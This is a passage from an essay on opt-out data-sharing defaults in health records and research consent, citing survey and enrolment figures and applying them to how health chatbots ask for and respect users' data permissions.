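In most of these systems, a majority of people set no limits. An organisation might conclude that they are happy with the defaults. Critics of opt-out systems would answer that people can't find the controls or don't have the energy to use them. If people are happy with the defaults, telling them about a control should make little difference to how many use it.

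Public attention often makes a large difference to how many people opt out. When Australia tried automatic enrolment in two regions in 2016, 1.9% of people opted out. After months of national debate about privacy, the national rate was five times as high. England's opt-outs jumped in a single month, although the way to opt out hadn't changed. Some of those people had been content until they objected to the new plan, so the figures don't prove that a million people had wanted to opt out all along. But they do show that a person's earlier decision not to act can be poor evidence that they accept a new use of their data.

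There is also direct evidence that people overlook controls. *Sharing Medical Data for Health Research* reports a survey of 151 people who had just tried a health record they controlled themselves. Only 61 knew they could share it electronically, and 43 of those (28% of all respondents) knew they could choose which parts to share. Yet 91% were willing to make their information available for research, which suggests that many were content to share without knowing they could limit what they shared.

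Those two conditions are easy to confuse in usage figures. As a rough illustration, suppose that 28% of people know about a control, as in that survey, and that 43% of people would restrict something if asked directly, as in Indiana. If awareness and preference are unrelated, the share who restrict anything is:

0.28 × 0.43 ≈ 0.12

If 43% of people want to limit their data permissions but only 12% do, the organisation would see 88% leave the settings alone. Yet 31% of everyone, or about a third of those who did nothing, would have wanted a limit. The 43% and 12% figures come from different systems, so this isn't an estimate for any real one.

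*General consent* analysed administrative data on 178,223 patients who were asked for general consent, and found that the clinical setting and the way patients received the information both influenced their response. These differences suggest that silence doesn't simply mean contentment.

Still, some people leave their data unrestricted because they are willing to share it. In Indiana, a research assistant showed every patient the controls, and 57% restricted nothing. Most iCONCUR participants shared most of their data. In England, about 95% of patients hadn't opted out after a month of alarming headlines. A system that assumed people were unwilling to share would also get many of their wishes wrong.

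There is less evidence on tiredness. In Indiana, 95% of patients found the process easy, but they had somebody to help them and received a $50 gift card. The 2019 trial also paid patients to complete the form. Both studies show that people can manage one session of detailed choices, but not that they will answer a new request every month, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that long-term use of iAGREE is unexplored. Actual use also falls well short of what people predict in surveys. While 85% of patients who tried the iAGREE prototype said they would use such a platform, 32% of iCONCUR's pilot participants used its website and 44% of the people ATHENA selected logged on. These are different groups, but a company planning a permission screen should expect use closer to the last two figures.

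### What carries over to health conversations

The rates don't transfer to chatbots, because Indiana's patients were deciding about clinicians they had already visited at least twice, and iCONCUR's were mostly deciding about research. A chatbot user is dealing with a company, which may make her more cautious, but she may also want a quick answer and have nobody to explain the settings.

Asking people directly probably has the same effect in AI health services, because the effect appears in systems that otherwise have little in common. A chatbot company that puts its training switch three menus down can't treat an untouched switch as a decision. It could ask once and record "no answer" separately from "yes". South Carolina's "not ready to make a decision" would be a useful third option, as long as it left the permission off.

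Indiana's experience with notes applies even more strongly to chats. Its software could hide a coded prescription but left the doctor's notes unchanged. The woman's message is entirely free text, so a system like Indiana's would hide nothing in it. A chatbot that offers to withhold "mental health" therefore needs to warn users that their messages may still reveal it, a warning Indiana's patients never got.

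The Indiana clinic concealed its redactions from doctors, who then didn't know what to ask about. A chatbot can avoid this problem when it is answering the patient who set the limits, because there is no reason to conceal them from her. If she has hidden her prescriptions and asks whether a cold remedy is safe, the chatbot can reply that it can't see her medicines and ask whether she wants to mention any. She can then decide whether the answer is worth disclosing them, without changing her permission for anything else.
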